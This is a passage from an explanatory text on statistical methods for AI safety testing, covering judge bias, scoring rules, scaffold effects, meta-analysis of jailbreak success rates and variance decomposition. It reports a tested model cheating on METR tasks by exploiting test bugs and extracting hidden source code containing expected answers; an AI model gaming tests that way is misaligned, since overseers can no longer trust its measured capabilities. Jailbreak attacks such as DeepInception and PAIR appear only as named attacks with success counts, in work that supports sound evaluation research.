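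Error rates for single responses are not enough to validate best-of-$K$ results, because each extra response adds another chance of a false alarm. Testers have to check the whole procedure, including the step that picks a response, against reference verdicts for each goal.

### Estimating the judge's bias alongside the result

Evaluators often check an AI judge by reporting how often it agrees with people, but that figure doesn't show whether the disagreements are random or all lean one way. The AI Security Institute's *LLM judges on trial* notes that AI judges tend to favour models from their own family and can prefer longer answers or particular styles and keywords. In a side experiment on general answer quality, Nguyen and colleagues found that rewriting answers in a fearful tone lowered the average mark out of 10 by 0.44 with one judge and by 1.95 with another.

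The institute's researchers propose a statistical model that estimates such biases and the test result together. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, describe it as a regression in which the mark depends on who gave it as well as on what they were marking. For pass-or-fail marks from two graders on two AI models, one version is

$$\text{logit}\,\Pr(\text{success}) = \beta_0+\beta_1 G+\beta_2 M+\beta_3\,GM.$$

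The logit is the logarithm of the odds. $G$ is $+1$ for the AI judge and $-1$ for a person, and $M$ is $+1$ for one model and $-1$ for the other. $\beta_1$ measures the judge's general leniency, $\beta_2$ the difference between the models, and $\beta_3$ any extra leniency towards one of them. In the example of the two equally safe systems, the judge is 10 points too high on one and 4 points too low on the other, so its average leniency looks small and the problem would show up in $\beta_3$.

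Further terms can account for answer length, question difficulty or differences among graders. The method is Bayesian, so it gives a range of plausible values for every term. Testers can also set limits in advance for which effects are too small to matter, then check whether the whole range falls within those limits.

Dubois and colleagues' examples all use simulated data, so they show how the method works but not how biased any real judge is. The regression measures how far the judge departs from the human grader, so if the human labels are wrong or rest on a vague definition of harm, the estimated bias will be wrong too.

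### Scoring rules

Even with a perfect judge, evaluators must decide how to score results that are not a plain pass or fail. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, faced this problem in June 2026 when it measured GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon. A time horizon is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model can complete half the time. Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with its ReAct agent software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test or using forbidden strategies instead of solving the task. In one case, Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

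| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

Each rule depends on an assumption about how Sol would have done without cheating. Counting cheating as failure assumes that an honest attempt would always have failed, and counting it as success assumes that an honest attempt would always have succeeded. Discarding the cheated attempts assumes that Sol would have done about as well on those tasks as on similar tasks it attempted honestly, which is doubtful if models tend to cheat on the tasks they find hardest.

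The choice of rule would matter less for an ordinary pass rate. If a model honestly solves 50 of 100 tasks, fails 30 and cheats on 20, its pass rate is 50% if cheating counts as failure, 62.5% if cheated attempts are discarded and 70% if cheating counts as success. Time horizons are more sensitive because the high estimates depend on a few very long tasks. The Decoder notes that only five of METR's 228 tasks are meant to take 16 hours or more, and discarding the cheated attempts left several informative long tasks with no data. The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work.

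METR considers none of the three numbers a robust measurement. It instead relied on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied to judge that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. Quoting only "11.3 hours" follows METR's standard rule but omits its view that the figure is not robust.

The way a study scores unreadable answers can also change its result, though on a smaller scale. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six leading models on safety benchmarks, directly and inside scaffolds, the software that turns a model into an agent. A scaffold called ReAct, which lets the model alternate between reasoning and using tools, lowered Gemini 3 Pro's score on multiple-choice questions by 1.6 points when unreadable answers counted as unsafe. With those answers excluded, ReAct raised the score by 0.6 points.

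Gringras also compared an AI judge with a keyword rule for detecting refusals and found that the keyword rule would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings. For example, a scaffold's intermediate steps leaked information at a rate of 39.3% under the keyword rule and 4.4% under the AI judge.

### Test set-ups

The same study shows that the set-up can change a score considerably and that the reason is hard to identify. It covers 60,112 responses to four benchmarks, on social bias, truthfulness, unnecessary refusals and sycophancy (agreeing with whatever opinion the user expresses). Averaged over the four benchmarks, the ReAct scaffold and a scaffold in which a second copy of the model criticises the first answer each lowered measured safety by 0.8 points. Both effects fall within the 2-point margin that Gringras had set in advance as negligible. A third scaffold,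 map-reduce, lowered measured safety by 7.3 points, with a 95% interval from 6.4 to 8.1.

Map-reduce splits a question into sub-questions, sends each to a separate "worker" call and combines the answers. In most cases the workers did not receive the multiple-choice options. Gringras put the options back for 200 questions. Claude Opus 4.6 gave 189 safe answers when asked directly, 157 under map-reduce and 186 with the options restored. Restoring the options recovered 40% to 66% of the loss for three other models, but none of it for Llama 4. Some of the apparent loss of safety therefore came from altering the questions. Map-reduce still lowers scores on these benchmarks, but the drop is poor evidence that it makes a model's values worse.

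The average also hides opposite effects on different models. On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce cut Opus 4.6's share of independent answers from 49.0% to 32.2% and raised Llama 4's from 11.0% to 29.8%. The average change across all five models in that comparison was only 0.4 percentage points.

Question format affects scores even without a scaffold. Gringras gave five models matched questions in multiple-choice and open-ended form. Open-ended scores were 4.8 points higher on BBQ, the social bias benchmark, and 19.6 points higher on sycophancy. The best model on sycophancy also changed, from GPT-5.2 in multiple-choice form (57.1%, against 42.1% for Opus 4.6) to Opus 4.6 in open-ended form (75.0%, against 60.0% for GPT-5.2).

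These gaps may not be due to the format alone, because a program marked the multiple-choice answers and an AI judge marked the open-ended ones. An earlier account of the study on the forum LessWrong, *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, argues that a lenient judge is an unlikely explanation, because open-ended scores were lower on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The paper is more cautious, which is right because the judge had separate instructions for each benchmark and so could have been lenient on sycophancy and strict on MMLU. A stronger check would be to have people mark the open-ended answers without knowing which model wrote them.

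The two accounts also differ in their numbers. The LessWrong post gives a gap of 16.2 points on BBQ, based on a multiple-choice score of 83.0% that the paper now reports as 94.3%. The post also includes a sycophancy score of 6.0% for Gemini 3 Pro. The paper drops those 2,000 responses because an older model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had produced them. Removing them raises the average score without a scaffold from 29.2% to 33.8%, a larger change than any scaffold made to the average.

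Details of this kind can affect even official testers' results. The LessWrong post describes an exercise in late 2024 in which government institutes from the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore ran the same mathematics benchmark on the same model and got different results. They traced the discrepancy to how their software parsed the answers and the maximum answer length it allowed.

### Re-scoring the saved responses

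A different set-up needs a new run, but testers can change the judge or the scoring rule afterwards if they have kept the responses. Where more than one rule is reasonable, they should use all of them on the same material:

1. Before the test, write down what counts as a success, who or what will judge it, and how to treat cheating and unreadable answers. Name the rule that will supply the main figure.
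2. List the other defensible rules, meaning those that a critic could reasonably prefer for the same estimand. Keyword matching is defensible as a measure of refusal but not of useful help.
3. Apply every rule to the same saved responses. If a goal has several responses, give each judge all of them, or the same one.
4. Have people label a sample from each model without seeing the judge's verdicts. Include typical responses as well as disputed ones, and report the TPR and FPR with the counts behind them.
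5. Report every result, mark the one chosen in advance, and state whether the conclusion changes with the rule. If there are too many combinations for a table, plot them.

Choosing the main scoring rule in advance stops testers from picking whichever result they like best, and publishing that choice lets readers see any departure from it. An earlier version of Gringras's paper used keyword scoring, although its public registered plan had specified an AI judge. The current version follows the plan and reports what the keyword rule would have changed.

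Re-scoring saved responses is not enough when the judge also steers the attack. PAIR stops early once its own judge scores a response as a success, so the log lacks the later responses that the attack would have collected under a stricter judge. The re-scored rate therefore applies only to the responses collected under the first judge, and a fair test of the stricter judge requires running the attack again.

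## Measuring variation between tests beyond chance

Results that share an estimand, a judge and an attempt budget can still differ. Some of the difference is sampling error, and the rest is heterogeneity. Medical researchers separate the two with meta-analysis, a set of methods for combining results from several studies. Deeks, Higgins and colleagues (2026) set out the current rules in *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses*, a chapter in the handbook of Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence.

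In the jailbreak experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, for example, the AI judge counted 15 successes in 50 requests (30%) for DeepInception, the layered-story attack, on Llama 2, 16 (32%) on Vicuna and 25 (50%) on Qwen3-8B. Someone reporting these results would want to know whether the true rates differ, by how much, and what rate to expect on a fourth model.

### Common effect or random effects

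The common-effect model assumes that every test has the same true value, $\mu$. The result of test $i$ is then

$$y_i = \mu + \varepsilon_i, \qquad \varepsilon_i \sim N(0, v_i),$$

where $\varepsilon_i$ is the sampling error and $v_i$ is its variance, the square of the standard error. The random-effects model allows each test its own true value:

$$y_i = \mu + u_i + \varepsilon_i, \qquad u_i \sim N(0, \tau^2).$$

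Here $u_i$ is the gap between test $i$'s true value and the average of all the true values. The variance of these gaps is written $\tau^2$ (tau-squared). If $\tau^2$ is zero, the two models are identical.

Both models estimate $\mu$ with a weighted average that gives more precise results more weight. The weights are $1/v_i$ under the common-effect model and $1/(v_i+\tau^2)$ under the random-effects model. Adding the same $\tau^2$ to every variance makes the weights more equal, so small tests gain influence relative to large ones.

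The average $\mu$ is the one true rate under the common-effect model, but under the random-effects model it is the mean of a distribution of true rates, and there may be no AI model with exactly that rate.

Higgins, Thompson and Spiegelhalter (2009), in *A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis*, argue that a common effect is rarely plausible except in cases such as perfect measurements of a single physical constant. The nearest equivalent in safety testing would be repeated tests of one model snapshot under the same set-up, with a fresh sample of requests each time. There is no reason to expect three models from different developers to share a success rate, so a random-effects model is the natural choice for the DeepInception results.

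### The calculation for three models

Success rates cannot go below 0% or above 100%, which makes a normal distribution a poor fit near the ends. The usual remedy is to work with logits, or log odds. For $x$ successes in $n$ requests,

$$y = \ln\frac{x}{n-x}, \qquad v = \frac{1}{x}+\frac{1}{n-x}.$$

A rate of 50% has a logit of 0, and lower rates have negative logits. The formula $1/(1+e^{-y})$ converts a logit $y$ back to a rate, which always falls between 0% and 100%.

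| Model | Successes | Logit $y$ | Variance $v$ | Weight $1/v$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 15 of 50 | −0.847 | 0.0952 | 10.50 |
| Vicuna 7B | 16 of 50 | −0.754 | 0.0919 | 10.88 |
| Qwen3 8B | 25 of 50 | 0.000 | 0.0800 | 12.50 |

The weights add up to 33.88, and the weighted logits to −17.10. The common-effect average is therefore $-17.10/33.88 = -0.505$, or 37.6%.

Cochran's $Q$ adds up the squared distances from this average, $\bar y$, each multiplied by its weight $w_i = 1/v_i$:

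$$Q = \sum w_i (y_i-\bar y)^2 = 1.23 + 0.68 + 3.18 = 5.09.$$

If all $k$ tests had the same true value, $Q$ would average $k-1$, which is 2 here. Comparing 5.09 with a chi-squared distribution with 2 degrees of freedom gives a p-value of 0.078, so chance alone would produce a $Q$ at least this large about 8% of the time.

This result does not show that the models are equally vulnerable. With three tests of this size, and true rates that vary as much as the estimate below suggests, the p-value would fall below 0.05 only about three times in ten. Deeks and colleagues note that analysts sometimes use a threshold of 0.10 for this reason, and they advise against ever using the heterogeneity test to choose between fixed-effect and random-effects models.

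The excess of $Q$ over its chance value leads to an estimate of $\tau^2$. The simplest method, which DerSimonian and Laird published in 1986, is

$$\hat\tau^2 = \frac{Q-(k-1)}{\sum w_i - \sum w_i^2/\sum w_i} = \frac{3.09}{22.52} = 0.137.$$

If $Q$ is below $k-1$, the estimate is set to zero. The standard deviation of the true logits is the square root of 0.137, or 0.37. One standard deviation either side of an average of 37% gives a range of 29% to 46%.

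With 0.137 included, the random-effects weights are 4.30, 4.36 and 4.60. The new average is −0.523, with a standard error of 0.275 (one over the square root of the total weight). The average converts to 37.2%, with a 95% confidence interval from 26% to 50%. The common-effect interval is narrower, from 30% to 46%, because it leaves out the variation between models.

I-squared, which Higgins and Thompson introduced in 2002, is the excess as a share of $Q$:

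$$I^2 = \frac{Q-(k-1)}{Q} = \frac{3.09}{5.09} = 61\%.$$

Finally, a 95% prediction interval combines the spread of the true values with the uncertainty about their average:

$$\hat\mu \pm t_{k-1}\sqrt{\hat\tau^2+\text{SE}(\hat\mu)^2} = -0.523 \pm 4.303\times 0.461.$$

The multiplier 4.303 is the 97.5th percentile of a t-distribution with $k-1 = 2$ degrees of freedom. The limits are −2.507 and 1.462, or 8% and 81%.

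| Measure | DeepInception result | What it tells a reader |
|---|---|---|
| $Q$ | 5.09, against 2 expected by chance | Whether chance alone is a plausible explanation |
| Tau-squared | 0.137 on the logit scale | How much the true rates vary |
| I-squared | 61% | What share of the observed variation is not sampling error |
| Confidence interval | 26% to 50% | Where the average true rate may lie |
| Prediction interval | 8% to 81% | Where the true rate of a similar new model may lie |

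### I-squared is a share, not an amount

People often quote I-squared as if it measured how much results differ. Another way of writing it shows why it does not:

$$I^2 = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+s^2},$$

where $s^2$ is the typical sampling variance of the tests, about 0.089 in the DeepInception results. Larger tests have a smaller $s^2$, so I-squared rises even if the true rates vary exactly as before. With $\tau^2$ fixed at 0.137, I-squared would be about 24% with 10 requests per model, 61% with 50, 94% with 500 and 99% with 5,000.

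In *Undue reliance on I2 in assessing heterogeneity may mislead*, Rücker, Schwarzer and colleagues (2008) took a real meta-analysis and simulated larger versions of its trials. The estimates of tau-squared stayed the same on average, while I-squared rose to nearly 100%.

I-squared can therefore be higher for a set of results that varies less. Suppose three models are each tested on 5,000 requests and fail on 10%, 11% and 12% of them. I-squared is 80%, compared with 61% for DeepInception, where the rates ranged from 30% to 50%. The standard deviation of the true logits ranks the two sets correctly, at about 0.09 for the three models and 0.37 for DeepInception.

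Deeks and colleagues give a rough guide to I-squared: 0% to 40% might not be important, and 75% to 100% is "considerable" heterogeneity. They wrote it for randomised medical trials and warn that thresholds can mislead. Benchmarks often have thousands of items, so I-squared can reach the top band even when the differences are too small for anyone to act on. In small red-team exercises, a low I-squared may only mean that the tests were too imprecise to show real differences. Rücker and colleagues recommend judging heterogeneity by its practical importance. For a safety test, this means converting tau-squared back into rates and asking whether the spread would change a decision.

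### Confidence intervals and prediction intervals

The confidence interval of a random-effects average can be narrow even when results vary widely, because it describes only the uncertainty about the average. Higgins and colleagues illustrate this by comparing eight real trials of albumin, a blood protein, that had no detectable heterogeneity with 80 invented studies whose effects differed greatly in size and direction. Both sets had the same average, and their confidence intervals also matched because the heterogeneity offset the precision added by the extra studies.

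A prediction interval shows the difference. *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis* (Mátrai, Kói and colleagues, 2026) recalculated a meta-analysis of seven trials of an antidepressant. On average, the drug lowered scores on a 60-point depression scale by 3.6 points more than a placebo did, with a confidence interval from 2.2 to 5.0. The widest prediction interval ran from an 8.1-point advantage to a 0.9-point disadvantage, so the drug might work no better than a placebo in some groups of patients similar to those studied.

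Statisticians disagree about the multiplier in the formula, and with three tests the choice matters enormously:

| Multiplier | Prediction interval for DeepInception |
|---|---|
| Normal distribution (1.96) | 19% to 59% |
| t-distribution, $k-1$ degrees of freedom (4.303) | 8% to 81% |
| t-distribution, $k-2$ degrees of freedom (12.706) | 0.2% to 99.5% |

Higgins and colleagues proposed $k-2$ in 2009 and called it a compromise. Mátrai and colleagues find no convincing theoretical basis for it. The Cochrane handbook now uses $k-1$, and so does Cochrane's software when the analyst uses the same t-distribution for the confidence interval around the average. Veroniki and McKenzie (2024) explain in *Introduction to new random-effects methods in RevMan* that matching the multipliers makes the two intervals identical when the estimated heterogeneity is zero.

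So $k-1$ is the convention to follow, but Deeks and colleagues encourage prediction intervals only when there are about five studies or more. With fewer, the interval can be far too wide or far too narrow. In Mátrai and colleagues' simulations with three studies, the t-based intervals contained a new study's true effect almost 100% of the time, instead of 95%. Another method averaged 95% coverage with five studies, but typically by covering over 99% of the true effects in most simulated meta-analyses and as little as 20% to 60% in a few.

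The range from 8% to 81% is therefore useful as a warning that three results provide very little information about a fourth model. A summary should not present the range as a forecast.

### How far the calculation can be trusted

The estimate of tau-squared is very uncertain. The Q-profile method finds the values of tau-squared that are compatible with the observed spread, and for the DeepInception results its 95% interval runs from 0 to about 8.4. A value of 0 would mean that the three models have the same true rate, while 8.4 would mean that the true rates of similar models range from under 1% to over 99%. The corresponding interval for I-squared is 0% to 99%, so quoting "61%" on its own suggests far more knowledge than three tests can provide.

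A better estimation method cannot make up for having few studies. Restricted maximum likelihood (REML), now the default in Cochrane's software, finds the $\tau^2$ that best fits the results after allowing for the average also being an estimate. Veroniki and McKenzie report that the older DerSimonian–Laird method often underestimates heterogeneity when studies are few. In one example, on acupuncture for period pain, DerSimonian–Laird gave 1.43 and REML gave 2.82. For DeepInception, the two methods give similar estimates, 0.137 and 0.135. Adding studies reduces the uncertainty only slowly. In another of Veroniki and McKenzie's examples, 17 studies of hospital admissions still gave an interval for $\tau^2$ from 0.05 to 0.84.

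The confidence interval for the average also depends on the method. Treating the estimated $\tau^2$ as exact gives the interval from 26% to 50%. Hartung and Knapp, and independently Sidik and Jonkman, proposed an adjustment that recalculates the standard error from the observed spread and uses a t-distribution with $k-1$ degrees of freedom. The adjusted interval is 16% to 66%. Deeks and colleagues generally prefer it when $\hat\tau^2$ is above zero and there are more than two studies. They warn that with only two or three studies the unadjusted interval may be too narrow and the adjusted one too wide, and they advise comparing both.

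These problems would arise with any three results. Others come from how Nguyen and colleagues ran their test.

All three models received the same 50 requests, but the formulas assume that each result has its own independent sampling error. If a request that works on one model tends to work on the others, an unusually easy set of requests raises all three rates together. The differences between the models are then more reliable than the formulas imply, and the average is less reliable as a guide to other requests. If the errors of any two models had a correlation of 0.5, chance would produce a $Q$ of only about 1 on average, and the p-value would fall from 8% to about 0.6%. The standard error of the common-effect average would be about 1.4 times as large. Calculating the actual correlation requires each model's result on each request, which the published totals do not include.

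The three models are not a random sample either. Higgins and colleagues point out that medical studies aren't a random sample, and that a random-effects analysis doesn't need one. In its Bayesian form, the analysis rests on a judgement called exchangeability, which means that the true values may differ but nobody could say in advance which would be higher. That judgement is questionable here, because Llama 2 and Vicuna date from 2023 and Qwen3 from 2025, and Vicuna was built from a Llama model. The three are not exchangeable for anyone who expects newer models to resist jailbreaks better, or related models to behave alike. Even if they are exchangeable, the interval for a "similar new model" applies only to another small open-weight model, not to a large commercial system with its own filters.

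Tau-squared can also include differences in measurement error. Higgins and colleagues write each study's value as a true effect plus a bias and note that an ordinary random-effects analysis cannot separate the two. The AI judge, Qwen3-30B, belongs to the same family as the model with the highest rate. If it scored that model's answers as more specific or convincing than they were, part of the 0.137 would come from the judge's scoring error.

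### Results of 0% and 100%

The logit of 0% or 100% is infinite, so the calculation fails when an attack never works or always works. This is common in safety tests. Five of the eight attacks in Nguyen and colleagues' experiment had a success rate of 0% or 100% on at least one model under the AI judge.

The usual repair adds 0.5 to the successes and 0.5 to the failures, but this arbitrary adjustment has too much influence on the average. For the persuasion attack, which succeeded on 11, 50 and 18 of 50 requests, the perfect score becomes 50.5 successes and 0.5 failures. Its logit is then 4.62, with a variance of 2.02, about 20 times that of the other two results. The common-effect average therefore gives the perfect score only 2% of the total weight and comes to 32%, although the attack succeeded on 79 of 150 requests, or 53%. The random-effects average is 52%, because the large $\tau^2$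 makes the weights more equal.

It's better to model the counts directly with a logistic regression that includes a random effect for each test. This requires no correction for rates of 0% or 100%, because a binomial distribution allows for both. Some analysts instead use the double arcsine transformation, which is also defined at both extremes and has a variance that depends only on the number of items. But converting an average back into a rate requires choosing a single sample size for tests of different sizes.

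No method can measure variation between tests well when nearly all the results are zero. Veroniki and McKenzie warn that DerSimonian–Laird and REML tend to underestimate heterogeneity when events are rare. If three models fail on 0, 0 and 1 of 200 requests, an estimated $\tau^2$ of zero shows only that the tests recorded too few failures to measure variation.

### Explaining the variation

When results vary, researchers can look for a cause with subgroup analysis or meta-regression. A subgroup analysis divides the tests into groups and checks whether their results differ by more than chance would explain. Meta-regression makes a similar check using one or more characteristics of the tests as predictors, including numerical ones such as a model's size.

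With few tests, almost any explanation will seem to work. For example, if Llama 2 and Vicuna form one group and Qwen3 the other, variation between the groups accounts for 5.04 of the total $Q$ of 5.09 (p = 0.025), and almost none remains within the older pair. This grouping makes newer models seem more vulnerable to DeepInception.

But the same division also separates two 7-billion-parameter models built on Llama from Qwen3, which has 8 billion parameters, is not built on Llama, and belongs to the judge's family. Nguyen and colleagues also ran Qwen3 at a temperature of 0.6 and the other two at 0.8. Each of these differences could explain the three results equally well. The p-value is also too small, because the division was chosen after seeing which result stood out.

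Deeks and colleagues advise against meta-regression with fewer than ten studies and regard explanations devised after seeing the results as, at best, ideas for further research. Their subgroup test also requires that no participant appear in more than one group, and evaluations that share requests do not meet the equivalent condition. Directly testing an explanation, by running Qwen3 at both temperatures or having a judge from another family mark the saved responses, would be more informative than any of these analyses.

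### An average over 20 studies

Adding studies makes the estimates steadier without making an average meaningful. *A meta-analysis on the performance of machine-learning based language models* (Rohde, Klingwort and Borgs, 2025) shows this for programs that classify Twitter posts by sentiment, for example as positive or negative. It combines 195 accuracy figures from 20 studies into an average of 80%, with a confidence interval from 75% to 85%.

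$Q$ was 518,042, whereas chance alone would produce about 194. Like I-squared, $Q$ grows with the size of the tests, so it rules out chance alone but does not show how much the accuracies differ. Each study supplied between 2 and 39 figures, so Rohde and colleagues used a three-level model, which estimates the variance between and within studies separately. About 71% of the variation was between studies and 29% was within them, so sampling error accounted for almost none of it.

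The variances are more useful. On the double arcsine scale, they are 0.020 between studies and 0.008 within them, which gives a combined standard deviation of 0.167. With an average accuracy of 80%, and ignoring the uncertainty in these estimates, about 95% of true accuracies would fall between 49% and 98%. Guessing in a task with two equally common classes gives 50% accuracy, so this range runs from roughly chance to nearly perfect.

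Rohde and colleagues then tried to explain the variation with 12 study characteristics, including the type of classifier, the language of the posts and the number of sentiment classes. The full model explained about a third of the variance between studies and 30% of the variance within them. A version that penalised complexity more heavily explained none of the variance between studies, and the average stayed at 80% throughout.

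Part of the trouble is that accuracy means different things on different sets of posts. If 90% of the posts in a set are positive, a program that labels everything positive will be 90% accurate, but on a balanced set it would be only 50% accurate. Rohde and colleagues therefore say that overall accuracy is often misleading, and ask researchers to publish the full table of correct and incorrect labels for each class. Someone choosing a classifier could then compare studies with the same number of classes and a similar balance, which would be a better guide than the 80%.

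## Modelling the separate sources of variation

Averaging over whole studies combines variation from many sources into one or two numbers, such as tau-squared. Item-level logs record each mark with the request, attempt, judge, test set-up and model version, so testers can estimate how much each of these contributes to the variation. They can then see whether adding judges, requests or repeats would most reduce the uncertainty in a result.

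An analyst can separate the effects of different factors only if those factors vary independently in the log. If one judge marked every response, the log contains no information about how much judges differ. If each model had its own judge, nobody can tell whether a difference in scores comes from the models or from the judges.

### Why more responses cannot replace more items

Testers often send every request several times and average the results. Zhang, Cai and Chen (2025), in *Beyond the Singular*, calculated what this achieves. Suppose each item $i$ has its own probability of success, $p_i$, and these probabilities have mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ across all items of that kind. If testers draw $n$ items and collect $k$ responses to each, the variance of the overall success rate is

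$$\text{Var}(\hat\mu) = \frac{\mu-\mu^2-\sigma^2}{nk} + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}.$$

The term with $nk$ comes from the randomness of individual responses, and it shrinks towards zero as $k$ grows. The term $\sigma^2/n$ comes from the choice of items and does not contain $k$, so only more items can reduce it.

For example, take an average success rate of 30% and a standard deviation between items of 30 points:

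| Items | Responses per item | Total responses | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 6.5 points |
| 50 | 10 | 500 | 4.5 points |
| 50 | 100 | 5,000 | 4.3 points |
| 500 | 1 | 500 | 2.0 points |

With 50 items, even unlimited responses would leave a standard error of 4.2 points. Collecting one response to each of 500 different items more than halves that error.

Real results follow the same pattern. Zhang and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 8B 50 times on each of the 541 prompts in IFEval, a test of following instructions. The model scored 71.1%, with a standard error of 1.51 points. By the formula, the standard error would have been about 1.95 points with one response per prompt and 1.50 with unlimited responses. Some repetition is still worthwhile, because the best and worst single runs were 8.3 points apart.

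The formula assumes that items are independent, but attacks that testers build around a known weakness often are not. In *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2026) took four prompt sets from Garak, a toolkit for finding security flaws in models, and grouped the prompts in each set by similarity of meaning. Counting every prompt as independent overstated the number of independent samples by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6. On one set, two small models had success rates of 31% and 21% when every prompt counted equally, but 26% and 24% when every group counted equally. The gap shrank partly because the estimand changed from the average prompt to the average kind of prompt.

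### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

Whether the interval should include variation between items depends on what the score is meant to describe. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published guidance on this in February 2026, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3; Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., 2026). It distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on a fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on all the questions that could have been in the set.

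Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy have the same estimate, the average score, but different intervals. For benchmark accuracy the items are fixed, so the interval reflects only the randomness of responses. In the IFEval example, this gives a standard error of 0.18 points and a 95% interval from 70.8% to 71.4%. The interval for generalized accuracy also includes variation from the choice of items, and runs from 68.1% to 74.1%. The narrow interval is right for a claim about these 541 prompts, and the wide one for a claim about following instructions of this kind.

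A report can easily give an interval that covers only reruns of the same test while implying a claim about other questions. *Towards Reproducible LLM Evaluation* (Blackwell, Barry and Cohn, 2024) repeated a test of 100 questions about compass directions and calculated a range for the score on a rerun. It recommends adding repeats until that range is about one percentage point wide. But if a score of 83% on 100 questions is used to estimate performance on other questions about directions, the choice of questions alone could make the estimate wrong by up to 7 points either way.

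Keller and colleagues also show how to estimate generalized accuracy with a generalized linear mixed model (GLMM). In a simple version, the log odds that model $m$ answers item $i$ correctly are

$$\text{logit}\,\Pr(\text{correct}) = \theta_m - b_i, \qquad b_i \sim N(0, \sigma_b^2),$$

where $\theta_m$ is the model's ability and $b_i$ is the item's difficulty. The word "mixed" means that the model combines fixed effects, such as the ability of each particular AI model, with random effects, such as difficulties that it treats as draws from a population.

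The data came from 22 frontier language models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (advanced science), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning) and Global-MMLU Lite (general knowledge in several languages). On GPQA-Diamond, three methods gave similar estimates of generalized accuracy, but their intervals differed in width. The textbook formula, which divides the standard deviation of the question results by $\sqrt n$, gave the widest intervals, averaging repeated trials gave narrower ones, and the GLMM gave the narrowest. For benchmark accuracy, the textbook formula's intervals were much too wide because it includes variation between questions. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the guidance, adds that some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

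The GLMM gets its extra precision from extra assumptions, such as the bell-shaped distribution of difficulty in the formula above. Testers can check some of these assumptions against the data. None of the three benchmarks tests safety, though, and the assumptions are harder to check where failures are rare.

A GLMM also separates variation between questions from variation between answers to the same question, which an average does not show. The models averaged roughly 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one about reading small tables and one about logical fallacies. On the table task, their answers to any one question were more consistent than on the fallacy task, but their performance varied more between questions. This distinction matters for safety because a model with a 17% failure rate may fail every time on 17 of 100 requests, which its developer could find and fix, or about one time in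 six on all 100.

### Adding judges, prompts and set-ups

The same approach extends to judges. If $M$ judges each mark the responses to all $N$ items, the variance of the average includes

$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{item}}}{N} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{judge}}}{M} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{item}\times\text{judge}}}{NM}.$$

Here $\sigma^2_{\text{judge}}$ measures how much judges differ in general leniency, and $\sigma^2_{\text{item}\times\text{judge}}$ measures how much they disagree about particular items. Adding items does not reduce the variance from leniency. *CyclicJudge* (2026) showed this on MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversations that AI judges score. Differences between conversations were the largest source of variation in individual scores, but averaging over the 80 conversations removed most of this variation. With a single judge, leniency accounted for over 94% of the variance of the final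 score.

Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, applied a larger model of this kind to AILuminate, a safety benchmark. Three AI judges marked 141 responses from four chatbots, using five wordings of the instructions and eight repeats. The main contributions to the variance of the average were:

| Source | Share |
|---|---|
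| Judges' general leniency | 43.8% |
| Differences between items in the same category of harm | 20.8% |
| Disagreement between judges about particular items | 16.7% |
| Judges' different reactions to the wording | 12.4% |
| Repeated judgments | under 0.5% |

Messing then used these figures to predict the precision of other designs. Using three judges and three wordings instead of one of each would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. The full design, with all five wordings and eight repeats, would cut it by only a further 5%, at 120 times the cost of one judge and one wording.

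Three judges are too few to estimate a variance well, just as three tests were too few to estimate tau-squared. The general pattern is more reliable than the exact shares. Judge-related sources together made up 73% of the variance with all three judges, and 68% to 83% when Messing dropped any one of them. However, the analysis measures disagreement, so it would not detect a mistake that all three judges make.

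Shares of variance can also make an important effect look trivial. Gringras attributes 15.1% of the variation in outcomes to the choice of benchmark and only 0.5% to the scaffold, although the map-reduce scaffold lowered measured safety by 7.3 points. The scaffold's share is small because individual pass-or-fail marks vary widely. If 75% of responses pass, the variance of the marks is $0.75 \times 0.25 = 0.19$. The average effects of the four conditions (0, −0.8, −0.8 and −7.3 points) have a variance of only 0.0009, about 0.5% of that. A report should therefore give effects in percentage points alongside the shares.

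The same framework applies to red-teaming data. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) fitted a GLMM to 20,812 simulated attacks to study how red-teamers' instructions affect attack success, with random effects for risk type, instruction template and target model.

### How HiBayES works

HiBayES is a framework and software package from AISI that fits such models with Bayesian methods. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *HiBayES*, start by writing down how the data are nested. Repeated responses belong to items, items to subdomains such as a particular coding benchmark, and subdomains to domains such as coding. In their simplest example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered coding and reasoning questions. In outline, the model for domain $j$ is

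$$x_j \sim \text{Binomial}(n_j, p_j), \qquad \text{logit}(p_j) = d_j, \qquad d_j \sim N(m, s^2).$$

Here $x_j$ is the number of correct answers out of $n_j$, $m$ is the overall level and $s$ is the spread between domains.

Assuming that all the $d_j$ come from one distribution produces partial pooling, which pulls each domain's estimate towards the average. This is a compromise between complete pooling, which gives every domain the same rate, and no pooling, which estimates each domain from its own data alone. The pull is stronger when a domain has few items or when the domains resemble each other.

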